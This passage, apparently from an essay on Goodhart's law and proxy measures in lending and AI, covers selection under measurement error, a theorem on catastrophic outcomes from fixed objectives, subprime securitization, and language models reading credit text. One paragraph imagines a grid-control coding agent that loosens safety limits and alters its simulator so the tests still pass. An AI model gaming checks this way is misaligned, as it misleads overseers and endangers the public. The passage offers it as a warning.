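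In the same example, the correlation between M and G among the selected cases falls toward zero. M becomes nearly useless for ranking the best cases against each other, which fits the usual wording of Goodhart's law, but G keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign. A bank whose score stopped predicting repayment among its top applicants could easily conclude, wrongly, that the score had become harmful.

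Their result depends on the assumption that the goal varies more than the error. Without it, stricter selection can lower the goal even when there are no extreme tails. For example, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the formula gives −0.25m. But the covariance between the measure and the goal, a + c, is negative here, so higher scores already tend to go with lower values of the goal. If the goal and the error follow bell curves, data from ordinary cases are enough to reveal this danger.

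Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case where ordinary data offer no such protection. The goal follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and the errors follow a power law and tend to be larger when the goal is smaller. In one version, the average goal among cases with a measure above 20 is about 0.0025, and it approaches zero, the lowest possible value, as the threshold rises. Surprisingly, the average falls faster when the errors' tail is thinner. Predicting how much harm optimization will do therefore requires knowing which cases the large errors affect, as well as how thick the tail is.

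### Very capable agents with a fixed objective

These results concern choosing among existing cases, but an AI agent that acts in the world can also create new ones. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves the strongest recent result in favor of systematic drift, and that result concerns such agents.

Marklund and colleagues consider a designer who gives an agent an approximate score for every possible outcome. The agent has an exact model of its environment and chooses the plan with the highest expected score. The researchers compare this agent with two baselines. An agent that acts at random does little good or harm, like an untrained robot that falls over. An agent that skillfully maximizes an arbitrary score may rearrange the world into something worthless. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen threshold between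 those of the two baselines.

One example is a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. Its score improves while the risk of a huge blackout grows. The designer could forbid this trick, but there are too many others to list.

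The theorem states how much information about the designer's preferences the score must contain to avoid catastrophe:

information ≥ D / p

The number p is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one specified outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D grows as good outcomes become rarer. Dividing by p is necessary because any one good outcome the designer describes may turn out to be unattainable, so the designer has to supply about 1/p alternatives.

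The amount of information required depends heavily on the numbers. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 on a scale whose maximum is 1, maximizing an arbitrary score gives a value close to 0.01, and p is one in a million. D is then about 2.3 bits, so the score needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues consider much larger quantities. For the coding agent, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

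The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another, but human preferences don't fit this assumption. If the bank regrets ruining one family bakery, it would probably regret ruining the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes, but they still treat each group's value as unrelated to the others' and leave fuller kinds of generalization to later work. Their result is therefore a good argument against relying on a fixed score where good outcomes are extremely rare and unlike one another, but it doesn't establish that real preferences have that structure.

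The theorem has two other limits that are just as important. It covers only objectives that score outcomes, so it doesn't apply to a system trained to imitate people's actions. It also assumes that nobody corrects the score after the agent starts learning about its environment.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, even a score that contains very little information can improve on the random baseline if the designer limits how hard the agent optimizes it. The table of bank loans shows the same pattern, with the best outcome between no optimization and the maximum. But the theorem proves only that a good stopping point exists for some score, and the designer still has to find both.

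### The conditions for harmful drift

Optimizing a measured objective systematically undermines the intended one under certain conditions, which an organization can at least try to check. When a system divides resources, further optimization eventually lowers the intended objective if raising the measure uses up something needed for a goal the measure omits, if returns diminish, and if nobody revises the objective or stops in time. The loss becomes severe only if performance on the omitted goal can fall very low. When a system selects among existing cases, being more selective eventually lowers the intended objective if the highest scores come mostly from errors. Selection does worse than choosing at random only if those errors favor bad cases.

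A scoring system that approves half of a bank's applicants does not select extreme cases, so it should be less exposed to rare errors than one that picks the best few from a hundred thousand. It may still divide a lending budget badly. An agent that can edit its own tests has far more ways to raise its score than a system that can only approve or reject a loan. Marklund and colleagues' warning applies mainly to agents of that kind.

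A measure's good record under light use is weak evidence of how it will perform under heavy use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore recommends validating a proxy under the same selection pressure it will face in use, while accepting that stronger optimization doesn't always reduce performance on the real target. For the bank, this would mean trying the system at m = 8 on a small part of its lending and checking what happened to the customers it turned away before raising m to 10 for all its lending.

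## How lenders and borrowers change once only recorded information counts

A measure can become a worse guide to what people want to know even if nobody optimizes it any harder. Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and 20 of them would default. A loan officer interviews all 100 and rejects 15 of those 20, but nobody who would have repaid. The bank lends to the other 85, and 5 of them (5.9%) default. A model fitted to these loans will estimate a 5.9% default rate for people with this score.

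If the bank then drops the interviews and funds everyone with this score, 20 loans in 100 will fail, but the model will still predict 5.9%. The credit scores are as accurate as before, but they predicted well partly because loan officers had already rejected most of the applicants whose scores were misleading. Testing the model on other loans from the same years wouldn't reveal the problem, because officers had screened those borrowers too.

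The error is largest where interviews prevented the most defaults. Among 1,000 applicants with a much better score, 20 might default. If interviews screen out 15 of them, the default rate is 0.5% with interviews and 2% without. The old model is off by 1.5 percentage points for this group, compared with 14 for the weaker group.

This is the selective labels problem again, since the bank has outcomes only for people its officers approved. But a bank that keeps interviewing applicants can use such a model for years without trouble. The damage comes when the bank stops interviewing, and relying on recorded information can lead it to stop.

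### Selling loans to investors who see only the file

Lenders once kept most of the loans they made. Through securitization, they sell loans in large pools to investors, who receive the borrowers' payments. According to *Mortgage Financing in the Housing Boom and Bust* (Keys, Piskorski and colleagues, 2013), American lenders sold less than half of their riskier mortgages to private investors in 2001 and over 80% in 2006. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) argue in *The failure of models that predict failure* that securitization changed which borrowers got loans, and so made the models that predicted default inaccurate.

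If the stakes for each of the 100 applicants are the same as for the baker, the lender earns $6,000 when a borrower repays and loses $30,000 when one defaults. Each interview costs $500. A lender that keeps its loans makes $280,000 if it interviews everyone and loses $120,000 if it interviews nobody.

Now suppose the lender sells every loan it makes. Investors who believe it interviews applicants will pay about $3,900 more than the amount lent, the average profit on the 85 loans that look good. They see only the score, so they pay the same for any loan with that score. The lender still makes $280,000 if it interviews. If it doesn't, it makes about $388,000, because it saves the cost of the interviews and sells 15 more loans.

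In Rajan and colleagues' model, investors work this out too. They would value each loan at $1,200 less than the amount lent unless the lender charged enough interest to earn $7,500 from every borrower who repays. Reliable borrowers end up paying more interest because the lender didn't interview applicants.

A lender that has to keep some of its loans, and can't choose which, still has a reason to interview borrowers. With these invented figures, interviews are profitable as long as it sells no more than about 79% of its loans. An earlier draft of the article, *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009), proves more generally that lenders gather soft information only if the share they sell is low enough, and rely on hard information alone once it is high enough. Letting lenders choose which loans to sell doesn't solve the problem, because they can keep the loans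 to borrowers they like and sell the loans they would otherwise have refused to make.

In the draft's model, a lender that keeps all its loans interviews only borrowers with middling files. It offers borrowers with good files a low interest rate and rejects those with bad files, because the file is nearly enough to decide. An interview can show whether a borrower with a middling file should get the low rate, a higher rate or no loan. Once the lender sells most of its loans, it offers everyone with a middling file the higher rate. So interest rates should follow the file more closely as lenders sell more loans, and old models for predicting default should fail mainly for borrowers with weak files.

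### What happened to subprime mortgages

Rajan and colleagues tested these predictions on subprime mortgages, which go to people with poor credit records. The data covered over 90% of the subprime loans that lenders had sold to investors, and the main results are for home purchases between 1997 and 2006. Over those years, lenders went from selling about 30% of new subprime loans to selling almost 85%.

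Two recorded facts stood for hard information: the borrower's FICO credit score, which summarizes credit history but leaves out income and assets, and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the home's value). According to the 2009 draft, these facts explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. The 2015 article's summary gives no percentages but describes the same change, in which lenders came to set rates based only on the information they reported to investors.

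The article also calls the neglected information "unreported" rather than just "soft". This is probably more accurate, because a lender may ignore even a hard fact in its own files if no investor will see it.

Forecasts of default got worse, which is evidence against the idea that interest rates became more closely tied to credit scores because the scores had become more accurate. Interest rates at any given score also became more alike, especially for scores below 600. If cheaper funding had led lenders to take on riskier people at every score, those rates should have spread out, because lenders that could tell who was riskier would have charged them more.

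Rajan and colleagues found that the interest rate on a loan also became a worse predictor of default. When lenders interviewed people, the rate put some of what they had learned into a number, so anyone who saw it received a little of that knowledge. Interest rates became more informative, however, at the Chinese state bank that made its officers answer for their ratings.

The main test in the 2009 draft fitted a standard default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict which later loans would default within two years. The model predicted too few defaults for every year from 2001 to 2006. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, compared with a prediction of about 6%. The error was larger for borrowers with low scores or small down payments. From 2003 on, it was also larger when the lender had collected little or no proof of income and assets. That fits the theory, since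 a lender without documents has the most to learn by asking questions.

A placebo test repeated the exercise on years when lenders still kept most of their loans. For loans with little documentation, models fitted to 1997–98 and 1997–99 predicted defaults in 1999 and 2000, respectively, with an average error close to zero. So such a model doesn't always go wrong within a year. But the test covers only a few years, and it can't separate the effect of growing loan sales from that of other changes after 2000.

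### House prices and other causes

The biggest of those other changes was the fall in house prices. A borrower in trouble can sell her home to repay the loan if house prices have risen, but often can't if they have fallen. Rajan and colleagues therefore refitted the model each year on all earlier loans, then added the actual change in house prices in the borrower's state over the two years after the loan. The table shows how much each version still underestimated defaults, in percentage points.

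| Loans made in | Fitted to 1997–2000 | Refitted on all earlier years | Refitted, with house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

House prices account for about 40% of the refitted model's error for 2005 and 60% for 2006. The draft calls this a stringent test because nobody forecasting in 2006 knew what homes would be worth in 2008. But the model was fitted mostly to years of rising prices, so its predictions about the effect of a fall were extrapolations. State averages also hide the neighborhoods where prices fell most. Some of the remaining error may therefore be due to house prices.

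The loans from 2004 and earlier are better evidence. The national house price index did not fall below its level of two years earlier until August 2007, so those borrowers mostly had two years of stable or rising prices. The model still underestimated their defaults, and adding house prices to it made little difference.

Even so, the evidence that soft information was lost seems to begin only with loans made in 2003. For 2001 and 2002 loans, the refitted models' prediction errors were about as large for borrowers with full documentation as for those without it. A general cause, such as a weak economy, would explain that better than a loss of soft information.

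The borrowers who took out loans with little documentation changed too. Keys and colleagues write that such loans had once been extremely rare and usually went to wealthy entrepreneurs whose finances were hard to document. These loans made up fewer than 20% of new subprime loans before 2000 and about half by 2006. A borrower with no proof of income may have been a prosperous restaurant owner in 1997, but ten years later could just as easily have been someone whose payslips would have led the lender to reject the application.

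Something similar happened to the loan-to-value ratio. The ratio on first mortgages leveled off at around 87%, but many buyers also took out a second mortgage. Where lenders reported both, the combined ratio rose from 85% in 2001 to 95% in 2006. A model that used only the first mortgage would have missed most of this extra debt.

Comparing similar loans that differed in how easily lenders could sell them gives better evidence of cause and effect. Investors treated a FICO score of 620 as a cutoff, though borrowers scoring 619 and 621 pose nearly the same risk. Keys and colleagues report that lenders sold almost twice as many poorly documented loans just above the cutoff as just below it. According to Rajan and colleagues' account of this work, the loans that were easier to sell also defaulted more than others with similar recorded risk. Lenders may have used 620 as their own rule for when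 to examine an applicant more closely, which could explain both results.

Comparisons of loans that lenders sold with those they kept show mixed results. Elul (2015), in *Securitization and Mortgage Default*, found that adjustable-rate mortgages to borrowers with good credit became delinquent at a 30% higher rate if lenders had sold them privately. Among subprime loans, however, those that lenders sold defaulted less than those they kept. Elul's explanation is that some loans were so bad that they defaulted before lenders could sell them, which raised the default rate of the unsold loans. This is reasonable, but it leaves the direct evidence weakest in the subprime market, which Rajan and colleagues studied.

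### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas objected to the way governments used past statistics to forecast the effects of new policies. A statistical relationship reflects decisions people made under the old policy, and it may no longer hold once a new policy gives them reasons to decide differently. This objection, known as the Lucas critique, is similar to Goodhart's law, but it applies even when nobody is trying to influence the measure, as when the lenders dropped their interviews without intending to affect credit scores.

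In the example, the 5.9% default rate is correct for applicants whom someone has interviewed, but it is a mistake to use it to predict defaults without interviews. A better statistical method can't fix this if its data come only from interviewed borrowers, and a longer history can make the estimate worse by mixing the two periods. If the bank has 850 old loans with 50 defaults and 100 new ones with 20, the pooled default rate is 7.4%, still far below the 20% it now faces.

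The bank needs to know how many of all its applicants would default, and how many of those the interviews catch. Before it drops the interviews, it could find out by funding 50 randomly chosen applicants with this score, whatever the officer thinks of them. It should expect about 3 defaults if the interviews add nothing and about 10 if they work as well as in the example.

Regulators have the same difficulty. Under the international Basel II guidelines, the capital a bank must hold against losses depends partly on modeled probabilities of default. Rajan and colleagues warn that lenders' behavior can undermine such rules. They checked whether the safest class of mortgage securities had more protection against losses when it was backed by pools where the model's forecasts would turn out worst. The relationship was weak at best, which suggests that rating agencies missed or ignored the change.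 Standard & Poor's did not raise its predicted defaults on loans without documentation until November 2007, when it raised them by about 60%.

Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, doubt that loan sales are the main reason default models fail. They studied mortgages of all kinds from 2004 to 2016 and found that the models could be very inaccurate for loans from years other than those they were built on, even after 2008, when private securitization had almost disappeared. Machine learning did not solve the problem. They think the models usually fail because the link between what lenders record and what later happens to borrowers, such as a fall in the value of their homes, changes over time.

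Kiefer and Mayock also found that training on a mix of economic conditions generally made the standard model more stable, though it did little for a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. This finding and the warning against long histories can both be right if they concern different causes of instability. Recessions recur, so a model can learn from earlier ones, but the old data contain no example of lenders giving up their interviews.

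A default model's failure is therefore weak evidence that lenders have stopped using judgment. The subprime case is stronger evidence because of where the failures were concentrated, but it has no comparison group of lenders who didn't change their practices.

### Paying loan officers for volume

*Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2018) studies a trial that did have such a comparison group, in the New England small-business division of a large American bank. To get its loan officers to seek out customers, the bank cut the salaries of about half of them to 80% of the old level in January 2005 and added a bonus. The rest stayed on a fixed salary. Half of an officer's bonus score depended on the amount he lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on how quickly he decided.

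The bonus officers made 31% more loans, and their loans were 15% larger. They seem mainly to have approved more of the people who would have applied anyway. In the working paper's tests (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014, revised in 2017), the increase in applications was less than 1% and not statistically significant, although according to the published summary these officers attracted new applications. The bonus officers lent more than the customer had asked for in 17.4% of cases, compared with about 3.5% for the other officers.

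The new loans had about the same credit scores, interest rates and predicted defaults as the old ones, but 5.2% of them fell 90 days behind within a year, compared with 4.2% of the others. The weight of outside credit scores in the approval decision nearly doubled, while the weight of the officer's own rating of the borrower fell by two thirds. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that officers were overlooking negative information that wasn't in the file.

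They also fitted a default model to the bank's 2004 loans. In 2005 it still predicted defaults among the salaried officers' loans, but not among the bonus officers' loans. Both groups worked for the same bank in the same region and year, so a change in the economy can't easily explain the difference.

However, the model failed mainly on unusually large loans, and its 2004 data included few of those. The result is therefore less clear evidence about soft information, because a model can fail on unfamiliar loans whatever the officers know. Larger loans are also harder to repay, which could explain some of the extra defaults. But the model's success with ordinary loans doesn't prove that officers were still screening those borrowers properly. The model may have ranked the borrowers correctly while underestimating the risk of them all, as the old model does with the 100 applicants.

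The bank did not assign officers at random, although Agarwal and Ben-David call the trial a controlled experiment. Mergers had left the bank with two personnel systems, and it changed the pay of officers on only one of them. The two groups had similar applications and loans in 2004, and the study compared each officer with his own earlier record. But something else may have affected the branches on one system in 2005.

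The bank may not have lost money. If 100 loans became 131 and the original 100 would have defaulted at the old rate, the other 31 had a default rate of about 8.4%. That is twice the old rate but below the 17% at which the baker's bank would stop lending. However, the figures cover only the first year of five-year loans. The bank thought the defaults were too high and put everyone back on a fixed salary in 2006.

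### Entering the data until the application passes

Officers paid for volume can also change the hard information. Those studied by Berg and colleagues re-entered applications until they passed. The published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), covers almost 250,000 retail loan applications. The manipulation was widespread and lowered the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Officers with poor results manipulated the information more toward the end of the year.

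Suppose the pass mark is 60. Of 100 applicants who score 58, 12 will default, and of 100 who score 61, 6 will. If officers raise half of the first group to 61, the bank makes 150 loans with a recorded score of 61, and 12 of them default. The default rate at that score rises from 6% to 8%. A model refitted to these loans will estimate the new rate correctly, but it will overstate the risk of applicants who really scored 61.

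The lender could treat repeated scoring as a warning sign, but this would probably work only until officers learned to do the calculations on paper first.

Borrowers can manipulate records too, like the baker who borrows from her brother for the weekend. Rajan and colleagues looked for this in the subprime market. If people had temporarily raised their credit scores to get a loan, the scores should have dropped soon afterward. Such drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, but the default model had failed mostly for those with low scores, so manipulation probably does not explain the failure. Text may be easier to improve than a credit score, now that applicants can have a language model write it.

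### When a machine makes the decision

In all of these cases, people responded to financial incentives, and no AI system made the decisions. Kiefer and Mayock tested machine learning, but only to predict defaults on loans that lenders had already made. How much of this applies to automated lending depends on the part of the mechanism.

The arithmetic of the 100 applicants applies fully when a bank trains a system on loans that its officers screened and then dismisses the officers. The default rate in the example rises from 5.9% to 20%, even if nobody earns a bonus or neglects a duty. Subprime lenders took about ten years to reach the point of selling most of their loans, whereas a bank can automate its decisions in a day. The bank does, however, know the date from which it should distrust the old data.

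How much a bank loses this way depends on how much judgment it withdraws. The lender in the car-loan trial had little to lose, because its underwriters never met the borrowers.

The part about incentives applies less directly to a scoring system, which earns no bonus and doesn't skip interviews to save effort. But someone still decides what information to buy for it, and a lender that sells its loans has little reason to pay for anything that investors won't see. The people who enter the data also have their own interests. Berg and colleagues' lender is the closest of these cases to an automated one. A formula produced its ratings, and the officers still gamed it. A bank that automates its decisions but pays brokers or sales staff for each approval should expect the same. Taking figures directly from a tax office or another bank would leave its staff less to alter.

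### What retraining can repair

The bank can retrain its model on loans made without interviews once those loans have had time to fail. The table uses the same stakes as before and includes the cost of the interviews.

| | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews, old model | 85 | 5.9% | 5.9% | $280,000 |
| No interviews, old model | 100 | 5.9% | 20% | −$120,000 |
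| No interviews, retrained model | 0 | 20% | – | $0 |

The retrained model again predicts correctly that 20% of these applicants will default. That is too many for the bank to lend at the old interest rate, so it rejects them all. This saves the bank $120,000, but it is still $280,000 worse off than when it interviewed people. The 80 applicants who would have repaid get no loans, because the model can't distinguish them from the other 20. Since the bank no longer lends to anyone with this score, it won't find out if such applicants become safer.

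Retraining is also slow. If it takes two years to see whether a loan defaults, and the default rate at a given score rises by 3 percentage points a year, even a model trained on the latest complete outcomes will predict a rate 6 points too low. In Rajan and colleagues' test, refitting removed a little over 40% of the error for 2005 and 2006. A lender at the time probably could not have done as well, since the two-year outcomes of all the 2005 loans were not known until the end of 2007. Rajan and colleagues recommend extra caution until enough data from the new conditions have accumulated.

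Retraining probably did help with the automated car loans made during the pandemic, because lenders got the missing data automatically as borrowers repaid or defaulted. But they don't get the information an officer would have learned in an interview unless someone holds one.

A bank could keep interviewing a random tenth of its applicants after it automates decisions on the rest. Each year, it could compare default rates in the two groups to see how much the interviews helped, and at which credit scores. The interviews would also provide notes for training the model and keep the loan officers in practice.

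## Whether language models can use soft information

A language model can read a loan officer's notes, which a scoring formula can't use. It can also interview the borrower, ask follow-up questions and weigh everything the borrower said. This is the strongest reply to the worry that automated lenders lose soft information, because much of that worry dates from systems that accepted only numbers.

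Liberti and Petersen give several reasons why soft information is hard to pass on, and a language model may remove one without affecting the others. To separate them, suppose the officer records his two hours at the bakery, and the bank gives a language model the transcript and the baker's file. Four details from the visit present different obstacles:

- The baker explains that roadworks cut her sales from March to June. This information is text.
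- A pile of unopened letters lies on her desk. The officer sees it, but neither of them mentions it, so the recording leaves it out.
- She says in passing that she buys her flour on credit from her cousin's mill. Nobody knows yet whether this will matter.
- She says a café chain has promised to buy 200 loaves a day, but it has put nothing in writing. The bank can't verify this.

### Reading what officers write

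A language model can read the explanation about the roadworks, compare it with the monthly sales figures and conclude that the bad months are over.

Many lenders already have text of this kind. Small businesses often lack the records that consumers have, so the standard policy is to have a loan officer write an assessment of the borrower, as Stevenson, Mues and Bravo (2020) explain. They analyzed such assessments with BERT, an early language model that turns text into numbers a prediction model can use.

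Wu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction*, tested a more recent model on 2,460 short-term loans that a Chinese bank made to small businesses in 2008 and 2009. ChatGPT analyzed each loan officer's assessment and wrote a more consistent version. Wu and colleagues then trained models to predict default from 31 recorded facts about each borrower, with and without the text. Adding either version of the text improved the predictions. ChatGPT's version usually improved them more than the officer's and usually led to higher estimated profits.

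ChatGPT had no observations of its own about the borrowers, so it presumably helped by putting what the officers had noticed into a form that the prediction model could use more easily. But only 60 of the borrowers defaulted. A test on a fifth of the loans would include about 12 defaults, so a few cases could change which version looks better.

Cerchiello, Filomeni and colleagues, in *Can soft information survive organizational distance?*, also found useful information in officers' comments at a large European bank. The tone of the comments on 550 loan applications from Italian firms predicted default, even though the officers had a reason to sound positive because their bonuses depended on how much they lent. The comments also influenced the bank's decisions, but managers farther from the officer were less able to use subtle information, as Stein would expect. A language model can at least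 read a comment from a remote branch as easily as one from a nearby branch.

A language model can read an officer's comment more easily than it can tell what the officer meant. As with the two officers' 3s for honesty, one officer may write "reliable" where another would write "excellent", and a model would need many loan outcomes per officer to learn the difference. The officers in Chen and colleagues' study, at the company in Zhejiang, approved an average of 792 loans each in 2024, but very few of their borrowers failed to repay the principal, so even from that many loans a model might learn little about how each officer describes a bad risk.

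*Managers versus Machines* (Harding and Vasconcelos, 2022) found that machine learning could reproduce, with over 95% accuracy, the credit ratings that managers at an American bank gave to business customers. The inputs included soft variables such as the quality of a firm's management. This is limited evidence that algorithms can use soft information, because the predictions relied mostly on financial figures and the study did not test the ratings against defaults. Someone also had to judge the firm's management and record the result before an algorithm could use it.

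### What nobody recorded

The unopened letters are a problem of this kind. A video might show them, but only if someone pointed the camera at the desk. A language model that interviewed the baker by phone could ask whether she was behind on any bills, but she could say no even if she was.

Automated interviews could still recover a lot of soft information. A language model doesn't have to be motivated to conduct an interview, as Stein's loan officers do to make a visit, and each interview costs little, so a bank could question every applicant.

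The Zhejiang officers seem to have learned useful facts by meeting applicants, such as whether a borrower's family would help, but the gains were small. Each sign of soft information was associated with an improvement of 3.5% to 7.5% of a standard deviation in the officer's contribution to profit. No language model was used to conduct or score these meetings, so the study can't show whether a model would have missed the same facts, though its questions could certainly have covered the family.

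He, Huang and Parlatore (2024) model this kind of moving boundary in *Information Span in Credit Market Competition*. They distinguish how many aspects of a borrower the data cover from how precisely the data measure them. As coverage widens, information that once came only from dealing with the borrower becomes hard information, available to other banks' data systems. A specialized bank that deals with the borrower can also assess the information that remains soft.

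### How a client's circumstances get lost on the way to an AI

Information can also go missing because it passes through several people before it reaches the system. Kurz, Magg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management*, analyze a client who explains her situation to a wealth manager, who then instructs an AI. Leaving out the legal conditions and any extra evidence, their three steps are

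s = D(θ)

P = T(s, w)

I = H(s, P)

Here θ is the client's actual circumstances and s is what she discloses. The manager combines s with his own aims and costs, w, to write the instructions P. The AI receives only I. Each step can drop or distort information, deliberately or by accident, and the AI can't recover it unless someone asks or another source supplies it.

In one example, an entrepreneur has €4 million to invest after selling her business. She may have to pay a debt within a year, but she hasn't said how much. The AI can choose among three portfolios, which keep €0.4 million, €1.2 million or €2 million available as cash. If the debt is €0.2 million, the middle portfolio suits her best. If it is €1.8 million, only the €2 million portfolio will cover it.

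The AI's input is the same whether the debt is large or small. Kurz and colleagues prove that no rule based on that input can guarantee the best choice in both cases, however capable the system is. The AI could choose the portfolio with the most cash, which covers either debt, but that is a worse choice if the debt is small. It does better to ask her, or to hold its recommendation until it knows the amount. The missing fact is a sum of money, which is hard information, so skill at interpreting soft information would not help.

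Kurz and colleagues also simulated eight decisions for four invented clients. Omitting the clients' debts led to two portfolios with too little cash, and errors in how the manager weighted the goals changed four choices. The simulated system followed its instructions each time, so a test of instruction-following would have found nothing wrong. Because the cases are invented, they can't show how often such losses happen in practice.

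### Knowing which remark will matter

The cousin's mill might be irrelevant for years, or it might close next spring, and the baker, who would then have to pay cash for flour, might ask the bank for more time to repay. Before language models, the bank would have known about the mill only if someone had created a field for it or the officer had remembered the baker's remark. A bank can now keep the whole transcript, and if someone asks where the baker gets her flour, a language model can find the answer in seconds.

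But the bank may ask only whether to give her more time. The remark then has to influence the model's judgment without anyone drawing attention to it. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, tested whether this happens in financial documents. (One of the two, Miao Liu, also ran the study of Chinese loan officers.)

Liu and Liu took shortened annual reports from 12 American companies and added a paragraph about a specific risk, such as a costly legal settlement. They measured the paragraph's influence as

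influence = judgment with the risk paragraph − average judgment with a neutral paragraph in its place

They averaged over five neutral paragraphs, because any change in wording can shift a model's answer slightly. Then they lengthened the document with unrelated accounting and legal text, up to 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about the length of a novel. The table shows the influence in percentage points for two of the models.

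| Length in tokens | Small model (Qwen3.5 9B), chance of recommending a sale | Commercial model (Qwen3.8-max), estimated chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.2 | 6.1 |
| 8,000 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| 32,000 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| 128,000 | 0.4 | 3.2 |

At lengths of 32,000 tokens or more, the risk affected the small model's judgment no more than an irrelevant paragraph did. Yet when Liu and Liu asked directly about the risk, the model found it for all 12 companies at every length. The added text had nothing to do with the companies, so it didn't justify giving the risk less weight.

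The evidence is weaker for more capable models. The commercial model's decline could be due to chance, although at 128,000 tokens the risk no longer had a clearly greater effect than an irrelevant paragraph. A larger open model, Qwen3.5 27B, responded to the risk at every length, but its response fell from 10.5 points to 3.4. Liu and Liu didn't test the strongest models of 2026, which may do better.

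They also removed real disclosures from 20 actual annual reports. In short excerpts, the removal changed the larger open model's judgment by 3.7 points on average, though the margin of error just included zero. In the complete reports, the removal made no difference, even though the model could find the disclosure in all 20.

At a normal speaking pace, a two-hour interview at the bakery would produce about 18,000 words, or 24,000 tokens. The small model stopped accounting for the risk at a length somewhere between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. The comparison is rough, because most of the interview would be about the bakery rather than unrelated companies, but a bank shouldn't assume that a remark in a transcript will affect the decision.

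Liu and Liu tried several remedies on the small model:

- Asking what the document said about the particular risk, then placing the answer just before the final question, raised the influence at 128,000 tokens to 8.5 points.
- Repeating the original paragraph before the final question raised it to only 1.3 points.
- Having the model summarize the document in sections and decide from its notes removed the influence at every length. Even for the shortest documents, the notes omitted the risk in all 24 tests.

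Letting the commercial model reason for longer didn't help with long documents either.

The successful remedy is seriously limited because the question has to name the risk, so someone at the bank must already suspect that the flour supply matters. The bank could ask about suppliers, partners and family debts in every case, but this would catch the common problems and miss the unusual ones. An officer who remembers the visit and hears that the mill has closed may make the connection without a list of questions.

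### When anyone can write a good application

A language model can read that the café chain promised to buy 200 loaves a day, but that doesn't make the promise more believable. It can make the promise easier to check, for example by searching the baker's invoices for earlier orders or drafting an email to the chain. If the chain confirms the order in writing, the promise becomes hard information, but no similar email could confirm that the baker is honest.

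When lenders couldn't check whether a borrower's story was true, they sometimes relied on how she told it. *Words Matter*, a study of online lending between individuals, found that borrowers whose writing was more readable and positive, with fewer signs of deception, got better terms and were less likely to default. Language models can use such text too. *Credit Risk Meets Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo, 2024) used BERT to turn borrowers' loan descriptions into a risk score that improved default prediction. *Prompting is All You Need* (2025) reports a significant improvement from combining several kinds of text about consumer loans.

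These clues probably work because careless or evasive borrowers find it hard to write like careful ones, but they can now ask a language model to do it for them.

Cong, Guo and colleagues (2024; figures from the January 2026 version), in *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age*, simulated the effects of rewriting loan requests with ChatGPT. They took 231,144 requests from 2007 and 2008 on Prosper, an American platform where individuals bid to fund loans, and had ChatGPT rewrite the descriptions to be clearer, more compelling and more trustworthy. When people rated a sample of 120 requests, their willingness to lend was 1.45 points higher on a ten-point scale for the rewritten versions.

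To stand in for lenders, Cong and colleagues trained a model on the text and the hard information together, with a correction for the fact that only funded loans have known outcomes. They measured soft information as the extra return from using the text:

value of text = return with text and hard information − return with hard information alone

Hard information alone earned 14.4%. In the table, a false positive is a borrower whom the model expected to repay but who defaulted.

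| Loan descriptions | Return | Value of text | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.9% | 9.5 points | 6.8% |
| Rewritten, lender doesn't adjust | 14.5% | 0.1 points | 15.1% |
| Rewritten, lender retrains | 20.6% | 6.2 points | 12.2% |

If the lender didn't adjust, the text became almost useless and the false positive rate more than doubled. The rewritten descriptions were more alike, which made good and bad borrowers harder to tell apart. Retraining recovered some of the lost performance. Cong and colleagues attribute this recovery to greater reliance on hard information, whose share of the weight in the model rose from 84% to 88%.

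That can't be the whole explanation, because a lender that ignored the text would earn only 14.4%. Hwang (2026), in *Discussion of “Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age”*, interprets the recovery as a sign that the text became useful again. This seems right, because polishing removes much of what a lender could infer from a borrower's style but can leave the facts the borrower states. In one example, the borrower reports a monthly income of $1,920 and expenses of $1,550, and ChatGPT's version keeps both figures.

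The recovery also depends on training the model to predict repayment. Cong and colleagues built another version that imitated how Prosper's lenders had decided. It earned 6.2% on the original descriptions and 5.2% on the rewritten ones. The researchers write that adjustment more or less restores efficiency for such lenders, but after retraining the return fell further, to 2.1%.

Borrowers may have little choice about using ChatGPT. In the simulation, nearly all of them improved their chances of getting a loan by using it, however many others did the same. Once everyone used it and lenders adjusted, those chances fell back to about where they had started, or slightly lower.

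Hwang doubts that the model represents human lenders well. People tend to trust a text less if they suspect a machine wrote it, and some borrowers won't use a language model. He also points out that a borrower can give a language model her facts and ask for the most persuasive story, and it may then leave out the partner who left. Cong and colleagues asked only for a rewrite that emphasized whatever would help, so their simulation may understate this problem.

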